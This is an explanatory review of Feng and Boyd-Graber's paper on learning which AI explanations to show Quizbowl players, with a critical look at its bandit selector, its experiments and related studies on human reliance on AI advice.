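# "Learning to Explain Selectively": Shi Feng and Jordan Boyd-Graber on choosing which AI explanations to show people

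## Why might showing an AI's explanations fail to help?

*Learning to Explain Selectively* is a paper by Shi Feng, then at the University of Chicago, and Jordan Boyd-Graber of the University of Maryland. It appeared in December 2022 at EMNLP, a conference on natural-language processing. It proposes that a learned program should choose which explanations of an AI's answer to show each person for each question. An explanation is extra information shown with the answer that helps a person judge it, such as highlighted words or similar past questions.

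The proposal makes sense only if showing every explanation to everybody is a mistake. It might be, because people can mishandle AI advice in two opposite ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude, whereas reliance is what a person does. A person may distrust a system and follow it anyway. Seeing what an answer rests on should help people catch more of the AI's errors, but an explanation that simply makes them follow the AI more often will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. To improve their judgement, an explanation has to make them more likely to follow the AI when it is right and less likely to follow it when it is wrong.

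### Quizbowl

Feng and Boyd-Graber study this problem with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear or read a question one word at a time and interrupt as soon as they think they know the answer. The clues run from hard to easy. Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Quizbowl*, give an example that runs, in paraphrase:

> At the premiere, this opera's librettist played a man who wants a drink of wine before he dies. Early on, a man who lies about killing a serpent ends up with a padlock on his mouth. Tamino has to pass a series of tests. For ten points, name this Mozart opera about an enchanted woodwind.

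The answer is *The Magic Flute*. A player must know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played Papageno to get it from the first sentence, but only needs to have heard of the opera to get it by the last.

Interrupting is called buzzing. A right answer earns ten points, a wrong one loses five, and each player gets one try per question. (Tournament rules are slightly more lenient. Under NAQT's *Gameplay Rules* (2025), only the first team to interrupt with a wrong answer loses points.) If a player's chance of being right is *p*, a buzz earns 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above one third. Waiting for another clue raises *p*, but it also gives an opponent time to buzz first.

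When an AI's running guess is on the screen, the player has to decide repeatedly during a single question whether the guess is good enough to stake points on, with no time to look anything up. Players who ignore the AI lose speed, but if they follow it blindly, they buzz on guesses that rest on one obscure clue. Computers are good at recognising quotations and stock clues, while people are better at wordplay and at chaining facts together. Because every question has a definite answer, researchers can score every decision to trust the machine.

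### The 2019 experiment

Feng and Boyd-Graber's study *What can AI do for me?* (2019) led to the selective approach. Boyd-Graber was advising Feng, then a third-year doctoral student at Maryland (UMIACS, *Boyd-Graber, Feng Present Paper on Machine Learning Interpretability at IUI 2019*, 2019).

Their guesser, the AI that proposes answers, was essentially a search engine. It took the words revealed so far, found the most relevant document among Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, and returned that document's label as its answer. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose such a simple model because explanations of a neural network are approximations and may misdescribe what the network did. A search engine's guess is actually based on the retrieved document and the matching words, so if players gained nothing from seeing them, an unfaithful explanation was unlikely to be the reason.

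Players could see up to three kinds of explanation, which the system refreshed every four words:

- A list of the ten leading guesses with their scores. In one example Congo River leads with 0.1987 and Zambezi follows with 0.1121. The scores are not probabilities, but a wide gap between first and second place usually means a confident prediction.
- Highlighted words in the question, marking the ones that matched the retrieved document. A player can check whether the guess rests on a telling clue or on an incidental word.
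- Evidence, meaning snippets of the retrieved documents themselves. A player can judge whether they describe the same thing as the question. With highlights also switched on, the matching words stand out in both texts.

Feng and Boyd-Graber gathered 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had never seen. They recruited 40 enthusiasts through an online forum and 40 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The 2019 paper calls the second group novices; "crowdworkers" is the later term. After dropping people who had answered very few questions, they kept 30 experts, who gave 1,983 answers in total, and 30 crowdworkers, who gave 600. Most crowdworkers stopped at the required twenty questions, while seven experts played all 160. The experts competed against one another in real time, but the crowdworkers played alone with the computer because Feng and Boyd-Graber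 judged the task taxing enough for them without opponents. Comparing the two groups therefore can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of competition.

Each of the three explanations could be shown or hidden, which made eight combinations, including one with all three hidden. For each player and question, the system picked a combination at random, favouring those the player had seen least. Each player therefore served as their own comparison, which matters because ability varies so much in this game.

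To separate the influences on a result, Feng and Boyd-Graber fitted a regression, a model that adds up contributions from several sources:

chance of a right answer ≈ baseline + player + question + combination of explanations + game conditions

The player term accounts for skill, and the question term accounts for difficulty. Game conditions include how far into the question the player buzzed and, for experts, how many others were playing and how accurate the leader was. Each combination of explanations has its own term, which estimates the effect of showing that combination and is positive if it helped and negative if it hurt. The researchers could therefore also check whether two explanations together did better or worse than the sum of their separate effects.

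The crowdworker analysis estimated nearly 200 coefficients from 600 answers, about 75 per combination. Broad patterns can still be reliable with that little data, but small differences between displays deserve little weight.

### Who gained, and who trusted too much

The most useful single explanation was highlights for experts and evidence for crowdworkers. Adding highlights to evidence helped experts more than the two separate effects would predict, but crowdworkers got no such extra gain. When crowdworkers saw the list of guesses together with the evidence, they did worse than the separate effects would predict, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest information overload as the cause. Reading evidence means looking away from the question while more of it is appearing, and they think experienced players know when they can safely do that.

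These numbers are harder to interpret because players in the condition with everything hidden got no help from the computer. A gain from the guess list may therefore come partly from seeing the AI's answer and only partly from help in judging it. For this reason, Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the AI's current guess on screen at all times in the 2022 experiments.

Feng and Boyd-Graber measured how early players buzzed as well as how accurately they answered, because good players also buzz early. Without explanations, crowdworkers buzzed much later than experts. With explanations, they buzzed at about the same point as experts but were still less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber interpret this as misplaced confidence, calling the crowdworkers "too trusting" because their play had become too aggressive for their skill. Experts seemed better at ignoring bad suggestions.

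It is plausible that players relied too much on the AI, but buzz timing is only indirect evidence of this. Crowdworkers also gave more *correct* answers early when they had explanations, especially highlights, so some of their earlier buzzes helped them. And if the AI knows far more than the player, relying on it heavily may be sensible. A direct test of over-reliance would compare how players acted when the AI's guess was right and when it was wrong.

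Two questions from the expert games show how much the wording of a snippet can affect players' answers. One asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The evidence panel showed a passage about Thoreau refusing to pay his poll tax because he opposed that war and slavery, and highlighted the words the passage shared with the question. Three experts who saw it correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before the halfway point of the question. Among those without the evidence, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

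The other question described a book first published with a preface by Andreas Osiander titled *Ad Lectorem*. The AI correctly guessed Copernicus. The evidence snippet included the statement that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him", which supports the guess because Osiander wrote the preface. But a hurried reader could take the "not" as a reason to reject Copernicus, and three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers before the question was half over. These skilled players under-relied on the AI even though they could see both highlights and evidence. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose these cases as illustrations, and each involves only three people, so they show what can happen but not how often.

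### The same problem outside trivia

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, raised a wider objection to the early optimism about explanations. In the studies they reviewed, explanations had improved people's accuracy, but usually in tasks where the AI alone would have done better. They included the 2019 Quizbowl study in this group, but noted that it did not report the AI's exact accuracy on its questions. When the AI is much more accurate than people, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy and so appear to help.

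So they used an AI about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge the sentiment of beer or book reviews, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and other groups also saw explanations. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the predicted answer scored 88%. No form of explanation significantly improved accuracy over the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks.

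Bansal and colleagues split their results by whether the AI was right, a more direct test that the Quizbowl study lacked. On beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there. Bansal and colleagues also tried a display that gave reasons for the AI's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. People agreed less with these low-confidence recommendations, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve.

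Later studies have found the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not measurably differ between correct and incorrect advice. Both results can hold if, in a task with two options, an explanation raises acceptance of the AI's answer by *d* whether the answer is right or wrong. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, people's accuracy then changes by *d*(2*a* − 1). This is a gain whenever the AI is right more than half the time, even though people are no better at spotting its errors.

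Explanations may fail to help partly because people look for the wrong things in them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues, including Boyd-Graber, had 23 experienced trivia players compete in teams with AI agents built on language models. The best predictors of a correct AI answer were signs in its explanation of coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. But the players' choices tracked surface features, such as quotation marks and wording close to the question's. The teams leaned toward caution. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct AI answer, and gave up a correct answer of their own for a wrong AI one 1.7% of the time.

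Another possible reason is that many experiments never tell people whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed 74 studies, comparing each human-AI team with the better of the person and the AI alone. Explanations were associated with worse team results when people got no such feedback, and tended to be associated with better results when they did. This is a correlation, and only 24 of the effect sizes came from experiments with both explanations and feedback. Missing feedback can't fully explain the failures, since Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every item and still found that explanations had no benefit over showing the AI's confidence.

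Explanations can still help on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI and found larger gains over unaided people when the AI explained itself, though they treat that comparison as exploratory. Feng and Boyd-Graber also later described showing all the explanations as the most effective setting for accuracy in the 2019 Quizbowl study.

They argue for selecting explanations because results vary around that average. In 2019 they concluded that an interface should take the user's skill into account, and suggested letting a learning algorithm adjust the display, with the player's performance as its reward. In 2022 they criticized current practice more bluntly, writing that it "demands a one-size-fits-all solution". They said existing explanation methods cannot supply one because these methods barely account for the user's expertise,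 engagement or general trust in AI, or for inputs the model handles badly. They inferred that whichever fixed display works best on average, some players would do better with a different one on some questions.

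## How does the system learn which explanations to show?

Before each question, the 2022 system uses a learned program called the selector to switch each kind of explanation on or off for that player. This combination, called a configuration, stays in place until the question ends. The player follows the clues and the AI's guess as they appear, decides when to buzz, and gives an answer, which may differ from the AI's. The selector learns from the answer's score before it chooses again.

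Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the AI's guess on screen at all times and used separate switches for the highlights in the question and those in the evidence. In 2019 a single switch had controlled both, although highlighting the question alone had already helped players.

### From the guess to the display

Rodriguez and colleagues built the guesser on BERT, a neural language model that turns text into lists of numbers reflecting its meaning. The guesser averages these numbers over the words revealed so far. It compares the average with a learned list of numbers for each of about 25,000 possible answers, then converts the matches into confidences that sum to one. Rodriguez and colleagues trained it on single sentences because a model trained on whole questions relied on the easy final clues and learned little from the hard ones.

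The guess changes as the question goes on, and early guesses are usually wrong. In their tests, the BERT guesser was right about 9% of the time after the first sentence and 49% at the end. For a search-engine guesser, the figures were 6% and 55%. In the 2022 games, the system updated the guess every four words, so a question as long as the *Magic Flute* example had more than twenty updates. The configuration determines which panels are on the screen and stays the same throughout the question, but the panels' contents change with the guess.

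The system generates the explanations as follows:

- Alternatives are the guesser's five leading answers with their confidences.
- Evidence consists of four old questions from the guesser's training data. The system picks the ones whose BERT representations are closest to that of the current question.
- Question highlights mark the words that matter most to the guess. A method called HotFlip uses the network's gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a word changed, and the system highlights every word whose normalised importance exceeds 0.15.
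- Evidence highlights mark the same words wherever they occur in the four old questions.
- Autopilot is new, and advises the player whether to buzz or wait. The guess appears in red for "buzz" and grey for "wait", or in black when Autopilot is off.

Replacing the 2019 search engine with a neural network brought back the risk of unfaithful explanations. The BERT guesser doesn't look up old questions to reach an answer, and an importance score only estimates a word's influence.

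For Autopilot, the system normalises the confidences of the five leading guesses and recommends buzzing if the first is more than 0.05 ahead of the second. For example, the top guess turns red if the first two confidences are 0.31 and 0.24, a gap of 0.07, but stays grey if they are 0.31 and 0.28. Feng and Boyd-Graber tuned the threshold on a separate set of questions. The gap is a more useful signal than the top confidence alone because, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, their neural guesser often gave its top answer a score higher than its real chance of being right.

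Autopilot is also a baseline for the selector. Explanations might help people only by hinting at how confident the AI is, and Autopilot shows that directly, in one bit. A player who always buzzed on red and repeated the AI's guess would play just as the AI would alone. If players do better with selected explanations than with Autopilot, the explanations probably give them more than a confidence signal.

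### Twenty configurations

Evidence, question highlights and evidence highlights are three switches, which would give eight settings if they were independent. But the system can't highlight evidence that it isn't showing, which rules out two. Feng and Boyd-Graber permit five of the remaining six:

- nothing
- question highlights alone
- evidence alone
- evidence with one kind of highlight
- evidence with both kinds

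Alternatives and Autopilot can each be on or off regardless of the other settings, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 configurations.

### What counts as a good result

The selector learns from a score for how well each question went. Accuracy alone is not enough, since a player could do well on it by always waiting for the giveaway clue. The number of words a player needed is also a poor measure, because answering one word earlier is much harder near the start of a question than near the end.

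Feng and Boyd-Graber use expected wins (EW), which weights each correct answer by the estimated chance that it would have beaten an opponent. The weights come from Rodriguez and colleagues, who used records of human games to estimate what share of players had already answered correctly by each point in a question. That share grows as the question goes on, so later answers count less. A correct answer counts 0.3 halfway through the question and 0.05 at the very end.

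A high EW requires both speed and accuracy, because a wrong answer earns nothing and a right answer earns less the later it comes. A player who waits until the end of each of ten questions and gets them all right earns a total of 0.5. A player who buzzes halfway through each question and gets only five right earns 1.5.

Quizbowl penalises wrong answers, but EW, as Feng and Boyd-Graber describe it, gives weight to correct answers and subtracts nothing for wrong ones, so it is more lenient towards risky play. Under EW, buzzing halfway through a question scores better on average than waiting for a certain answer at the end if the player's chance of being right exceeds one in six, because 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05. In the game, a buzz with a one-in-five chance of being right loses two points on average. Rodriguez and colleagues also noticed that EW gave early buzzes too much credit on the questions people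 had played most. A selector that maximises EW could therefore favour displays that make people buzz sooner than they should in a real match.

### Predicting the score

The user model predicts the EW a player will earn on a question under a particular configuration. Its inputs are the question's BERT representation and fourteen hand-made features.

Six features describe the guess. They cover the confidence of the top guesses now and at the previous update, the change between the two, the gap between the top guesses, whether those guesses kept their rank, and whether they were among the top guesses at the previous update. Rodriguez and colleagues had used similar signals to decide when a computer should buzz, reasoning that a steadily rising guess is more trustworthy than one that keeps changing.

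Four features describe the player: accuracy so far, how early the player usually buzzes, average EW, and how far that EW falls short of an optimal buzzer's. The last four describe the highlights: the share of words highlighted in the question and in the evidence, and the length of the longest highlighted stretch in each.

Feng and Boyd-Graber leave out two details that someone rebuilding the system would need. The first is when they measured the features that change during a question. The selector has to choose before the question begins, so the system could run the guesser over the text in advance, but they don't say which point in the question the values come from. The second is how the model receives the configuration it is scoring. It needs this information to predict a different score for each configuration, but none of the fourteen features records whether alternatives or Autopilot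 is on.

Feng and Boyd-Graber state in their preprint that the user model's parameters do not change while the bandit, the part that learns during play, is training. New information about a player enters only through the features, such as the player's running accuracy. The same sentence about the parameters appears in the anonymous manuscript they submitted to the conference, but not in the published paper. Feng's 2023 job talk, *Evaluating AI*, includes a slide that puts an "offline warm-start" before an "online bandit" and lists warm-starting the user model among the lessons of the project. So the researchers probably trained the user model on existing data, froze it, and let the bandit adapt to each player during the game.

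### Trying options while the game is on

That second learner has to solve a contextual bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because a gambler with several machines can find out what each one pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the learner receives some description of the situation before each choice. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) applied the idea to Yahoo's front page, where an algorithm picks an article for each visitor and records whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one.

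In Quizbowl, the configurations take the place of the articles. If a player sees evidence and buzzes correctly at the halfway point, the selector records 0.3 for that configuration and learns nothing directly about the other nineteen. The selector has to balance using the configuration that looks best, which may only have done well early by chance, against trying others, which may lose the player points.

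Feng and Boyd-Graber train a separate selector for each player with an algorithm called LinUCB. They print neither its equations nor the setting that controls how much it explores, and the paper they cite for it, from 2002, actually presents a more complicated precursor called LinRel. Chu, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions*, give the standard form of LinUCB. For each question, the algorithm chooses the configuration with the largest value of

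θᵀx + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

The symbols mean the following:

- x is a list of d numbers describing this player, this question and one candidate configuration. Each configuration has its own x.
- θ is a list of d learned weights, one for each number in x. The product θᵀx multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, which gives the predicted score.
- A is a d-by-d table that accumulates the descriptions of past choices, and A⁻¹ is its inverse. The square root is large when x is unlike anything the algorithm has tried, so it measures the uncertainty of the prediction.
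- α is a positive number, set by the researchers, that determines how much the uncertainty counts.

Once the player has answered, the algorithm takes the score r, here the EW for that question, and the x of the configuration it showed, and updates its records:

A ← A + xxᵀ

b ← b + rx

θ = A⁻¹b

Here b, a list of d numbers, is the sum of past descriptions, each multiplied by the score it earned. At the start, A has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is all zeros. The last line is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear prediction while keeping the weights small when there is little data.

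The update is easiest to understand when x is a single number that always equals 1. A is then one plus the number of questions so far, b is the total score, and θ is close to the average score. The uncertainty is 1/√A, which falls from 0.5 after three questions to 0.25 after fifteen. The bonus for uncertainty therefore shrinks as answers come in, and the algorithm relies more on its predictions.

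An invented example shows how the rule can pass over the configuration with the best prediction. Suppose α is 0.5 and the choice has come down to two configurations:

| | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question highlights | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225 |
| Evidence and alternatives | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.17 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.230 |

The algorithm shows evidence and alternatives because they might work better than predicted. If the player does badly with them, their predicted score falls and the uncertainty shrinks, so the algorithm will probably show highlights next time.

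With any α below about 0.43, the algorithm in this example would have stayed with highlights. Li and colleagues note that the theoretically recommended value can be too cautious in practice and that tuning it may bring higher rewards. Without knowing α, another team can't reproduce how much the 2022 selector explored.

### Few answers, many options

Each crowdworker answered 60 questions, and the expert tournament had 144. Dividing these evenly among the twenty configurations would give three questions per configuration for a crowdworker and about seven for an expert. A single EW score is also noisy because it depends heavily on whether the player happens to know the topic, so three scores are too few to reliably distinguish a good configuration from a bad one.

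Shared features let the system learn more from the same data. Alternatives are on in ten of the twenty configurations, so if each configuration appeared equally often, a crowdworker would see alternatives on 30 of the 60 questions. If x includes a number for whether alternatives are on, all 60 answers help to estimate their effect. When Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on Yahoo's records, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context, and the advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

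Whether the 2022 selector got this benefit depends on which version of LinUCB Feng and Boyd-Graber used. The version described above has a single θ for all configurations. Li and colleagues also describe a version with a separate θ for each option, in which an answer given under one configuration doesn't improve the estimates for the others. With that version, the selector would again have only three answers to learn from for each configuration.

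The number of features matters too. A standard BERT representation has 768 numbers, and 60 answers aren't enough to determine that many weights. This is a good reason to train the user model beforehand, so that the bandit has less to learn during play. Even with only the fourteen hand-made features, the theoretical guarantee is weak over so short a game. Chu and colleagues proved that a modified LinUCB's total loss, compared with always making the best choice, grows roughly as √(Td) over T rounds with d features. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the average loss per question is then √(d/T), which is 0.48 for a crowdworker and 0.31 for an expert. Both exceed the 0.3 reward for a correct answer halfway through a question, so only experiments can show whether the selector learns fast enough to be useful.

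Sharing also works best when the effects of the explanations simply add together, but in 2019 the effects of the guess list and the evidence did not do so for crowdworkers. To learn about such a clash, the algorithm needs a feature for the pair and enough questions on which both appear. Both appear in six of the twenty configurations, which would be 18 of a crowdworker's 60 questions if every configuration were shown equally often. Feng and Boyd-Graber kept the selector coarse to limit how much data it needed. They would like a later version to change the display mid-question, and suggest it could also choose how many words to highlight, but each addition would give the selector more options to test on the same number of answers.

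## Did selective explanations improve people's play?

In both 2022 experiments, the players who used the selector scored higher on average than any other group of people. With the selector, experts also outscored the AI playing alone, and crowdworkers roughly matched it. But each experiment had only twenty players, spread over several conditions, and lacked the comparisons needed to show that adapting to the individual player caused the higher scores.

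### Two experiments, six conditions

The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk and played alone. Each answered 60 questions, in an order shuffled for each player. Before starting, they could explore the interface and turn explanations on and off. Their assigned condition began when they clicked a button to say they were ready.

The experts came from online trivia forums and played a live tournament. Feng and Boyd-Graber commissioned 144 new questions for it and divided them into six rounds. They placed the players in three rooms by self-reported skill. After each round, the top 20% of a room moved up and the bottom 20% moved down. Each room had six or seven players, so about one player moved each way.

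Feng and Boyd-Graber chose Quizbowl because it has a clear standard for a good decision, a wide range of players and questions, and a reason for people to pay attention to the AI. They expected competition and time pressure to keep players engaged. They also wanted a setting where a bad display puts the player at a disadvantage, because trying out displays in real use also has consequences for users.

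Feng and Boyd-Graber compared six conditions:

| Condition | What the player saw |
|---|---|
| None | The AI's guess without explanations |
| Everything | The guess with all the explanations, including Autopilot |
| Autopilot | The guess with only the advice to buzz or wait |
| Random | The guess with a new random configuration for each question |
| Selective | The guess with a configuration chosen by the selector for each question |
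| AI-only | No human player; the AI buzzed whenever Autopilot recommended it |

Random is a useful control because, like Selective, it changes the display between questions and often hides some of the explanations. If Selective does better than Random, variety and a less crowded screen are unlikely to be the whole reason.

Feng and Boyd-Graber did not include a None condition for the experts, because they had advertised an interface with explanations and wanted to keep that promise to people who were playing for fun.

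### The scores

Feng and Boyd-Graber compared the groups by their average running total of EW, the score that rewards early correct answers. They plot these totals but give no final figures in the text, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

Experts did better with Selective than with Everything. They also beat AI-only, a demanding baseline because the guesser was about as accurate as the experts. Crowdworkers did much worse than AI-only when they saw only the guess, but matched it with Selective. Their scores with Selective were "only slightly better" than with Everything, so most of their improvement seems to have come from having explanations at all rather than from choosing among them.

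The selector learned to choose among explanations for the experts instead of showing them everything. By the end of the tournament it had shown them question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives, which was also the order of usefulness for experts in 2019. It took about 60 questions to settle on this order. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that it may have favoured alternatives before then because a list of guesses is easier to interpret than the other explanations.

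Feng and Boyd-Graber regard the match with the 2019 ranking as a sign that the selector learned something real from the players' scores. It is a modest sign, because evidence is on in twelve of the twenty configurations and alternatives in only ten, so even a random selector would tend to show evidence more often. The two rankings are also not independent if the researchers pre-trained the user model on records of the 2019 games.

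### Small groups and missing comparisons

Feng and Boyd-Graber report no significance tests, error bars or group sizes. If they divided the players evenly, each condition had about four crowdworkers or five experts. Unlike in 2019, each crowdworker stayed in one condition, and the experts apparently did too, so differences in skill between the groups can look like effects of the display. If one expert in a group of five is skilled enough to earn 0.1 EW more per question than the rest, the group's average total rises by almost 3 points over 144 questions.

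Feng and Boyd-Graber also note that the gap between Selective and Everything grew as the game went on, which they link to the selector gaining data and the players getting used to the AI. But the gap is between running totals, so a constant advantage would also widen it. If players with the selector earned 0.02 EW more on every question, their lead would be 0.4 after 20 questions and 2.9 after 144, even if nobody learned anything. Learning would make the lead grow faster in later rounds, and checking for that would require the scores for each round.

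The evidence for personal adaptation has a bigger gap, because the selector may have learned what suits players in general rather than what suits each player. Two more conditions could have distinguished these possibilities: a fixed display of the most useful explanations, such as highlights and evidence, and a single selector shared by all players. Feng and Boyd-Graber left out smaller fixed displays to limit the number of conditions. They used Everything as the fixed display because of its results in 2019, when it did not yet include Autopilot. Selective could have beaten Everything just by showing alternatives or Autopilot less often, which a designer could do for everyone without any learning during play. The published ranking averages over the experts, so it doesn't show whether their selectors made different choices.

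Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they could not test whether a selector trained on experts and crowdworkers together would learn to show the two groups different things, as it should in theory. Quizbowl is too hard for crowdworkers without help, and competing against experts would make it harder still. They also list influences they did not model, including how accurate the AI is, how much control the user has and what the user believes about how the AI works. They tested only one task, because adapting the software and incentives to another would have taken a lot of work.

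The tournament had no None condition, so it can't show how much the explanations helped experts who could already see the AI's guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber argue that the 2019 study covers this comparison, but in that study the players with everything hidden did not see the guess either.

The crowdworkers' game may have been too short for a fair test of the selector. It ended after 60 questions, about as many as the experts' selector took to settle. The published counts of explanations are running totals, so the selector's choices must have shifted somewhat before the ranking did, but a crowdworker probably still spent much of the game with a selector that was exploring. A longer game might have shown a larger advantage over Everything, or that crowdworkers have little to gain from selection.

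### Did people and the AI do better together?

Players who blindly followed the advice in the Autopilot condition should have matched the AI-only score, but both experts and crowdworkers scored lower. Feng and Boyd-Graber infer from this that the other conditions "evince a synergy", in which explanations help players decide when to follow the AI and when to use their own knowledge.

This doesn't follow. The Autopilot scores show that players with that display lost points because they didn't reproduce the AI's play. They may have overruled good advice, or followed all of it slightly late because a person needs time to notice the colour and buzz. We can't tell from either possibility how players in the other conditions made their decisions.

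The experts' win over AI-only is better evidence. But synergy means that the person and the AI together beat both the person alone and the AI alone, and no experts played unassisted, so they might have beaten AI-only anyway. The experts also faced live opponents and the AI didn't, so it matters how Feng and Boyd-Graber scored a player when somebody else answered first. They don't explain this.

The evidence is even weaker for crowdworkers. They only matched the AI, which they could have done by following its guesses most of the time. A better test would report scores separately for when the AI guessed right and when it guessed wrong, as Bansal and colleagues did.

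### Later tests of selection

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Selective Explanations*, but their system edited a single explanation rather than choosing among several types. People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the help of an AI's prediction and highlighted words. The system predicted which highlighted words people would consider relevant and greyed out the rest.

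In the first study, with 118 participants, the system built a separate model from each participant's input, and accuracy did not significantly improve. In the second, with 161 participants, Lai and colleagues trained one model on the pooled input of earlier participants and used it for everyone who saw selected highlights. On randomly sampled reviews, accuracy rose from 74.6% with ordinary highlights to 81.8% with selected ones, a statistically significant gain.

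The second study's participants also became better at telling good advice from bad. They followed the AI's wrong predictions 31.5% of the time, down from 44.4%. The AI was wrong on half the reviews by design, so the overall rate of agreement implies that they followed its correct predictions about 94% of the time before and 95% after.

These two studies don't show that shared selection works better than personal selection. Everyone in the first study judged the same twenty reviews, and their errors clustered on two of them. When Lai and colleagues tried the shared model on those twenty reviews, it brought no significant gain either. But the second study does show that selection can help people without adapting to each of them. The Quizbowl experiments didn't test a shared selector, so selection without personal adaptation is a serious alternative explanation for their results.

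A closer relative of the 2022 selector is Ardent, which Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023), in *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, designed to learn the order in which each user should see explanations. The user names the object in a blurry picture, sees the AI's answer, and can then click through up to five explanations before deciding. The researchers tested it with 32 people on 70 pictures, many of them chosen because they are hard for people or for AI:

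| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 50.0% |
| People before seeing the AI's answer | 72.5% |
| People shown only the explanation they had picked as their favourite | 75.7% |
| People shown explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People shown explanations in Ardent's order | 83.4% |

Ardent's advantage over the other two ways of presenting explanations was statistically significant, and people who used it looked at 31.4% fewer explanations. The result also suggests that people are poor judges of which explanation will help them. However, each group had only ten or eleven people. Chan and colleagues also did not test one good order for everybody, so they can't separate personal adaptation from general learning either.

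Feng and Boyd-Graber rewarded their Quizbowl selector for good answers, while Ardent learns to make the user's final decision agree with the AI's. Accuracy still rose with Ardent, although the AI was right only half the time, so its users must have rejected many of the AI's errors.

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, pursued agreement even more directly. Their system, X-Selector, helped people trade a simulated stock for 60 virtual days. Each day it could show any of the 512 possible combinations of nine explanations. It predicted how much the user would buy or sell after seeing each combination, then showed the combination predicted to bring the user closest to the AI's recommended trade.

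The results depended on the AI's accuracy. In a period when the AI's forecasts were right 75% of the time, the 39 people using X-Selector moved closer to the AI's recommendations and generally earned more than people who had seen all the explanations or only those for the most likely forecast. In a period when the forecasts were no better than chance, the 35 people using X-Selector did not follow the AI more closely, and they earned less than people who had seen all the explanations. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, which makes the differences less certain. Still, showing an explanation that exposes a bad forecast helps a selector designed to raise the user's score, as in Quizbowl, but not one designed to increase agreement with the AI.

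### Quizbowl with stronger AI

AI has since overtaken good human players. Carroll (2026), in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, reports that Boyd-Graber's system recently answered about 70% of a set of Quizbowl questions correctly, compared with about 55% for people, so players can now do better just by deferring to it.

The tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel* test whether people still contribute anything. Gor and colleagues ran 24 matches between teams of up to three people and two AI agents, with 16 agents in all. The agents used models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. On bonus questions, which players can discuss and don't have to race for, each team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw both agents' answers, with explanations and confidence scores, before giving a final one. This produced 1,440 decisions about AI suggestions:

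| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Team's answer before seeing the AI's suggestions | 42.6% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better of the two agents on each question | 77.5% |
| Team's final answer | 81.4% |

The final answers were more accurate than a perfect choice between the two agents would have been, so the people added something. But the question writers had targeted known weaknesses of AI, so people might add less on ordinary questions.

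In the published version of the study, under-reliance was 3.7% and over-reliance was 1.5%, slightly below the preprint's figures. But under-reliance was much higher when one agent repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed the correct answer in 60.7% of these cases. A chart in the same paper, whose printed percentages appear to be a hundred times too large, seems to show a rate of 72%, based on only 25 cases. The effect is probably real and large, but its exact size is uncertain.

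Teams seldom revised their answers because of the explanations. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons for the revisions. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8% of revisions and the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, while explanations accounted for 4.4% and confidence scores for 2.2%. The recordings capture only reasons that were apparent in the discussion, so explanations may have had more influence than these figures suggest. The finding that players favour explanations with certain surface features rests on only 90 choices. Every team saw explanations, so the tournaments can't show how well people would have done without them.

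The players did get better at using the AI. When the agents disagreed, the rate at which teams picked the right answer rose from 27.1% to 87.5% over the rounds. Confidence scores did little to help them choose, because the scores were not comparable across agents. Teams that relied on them were right only 52.3% of the time.

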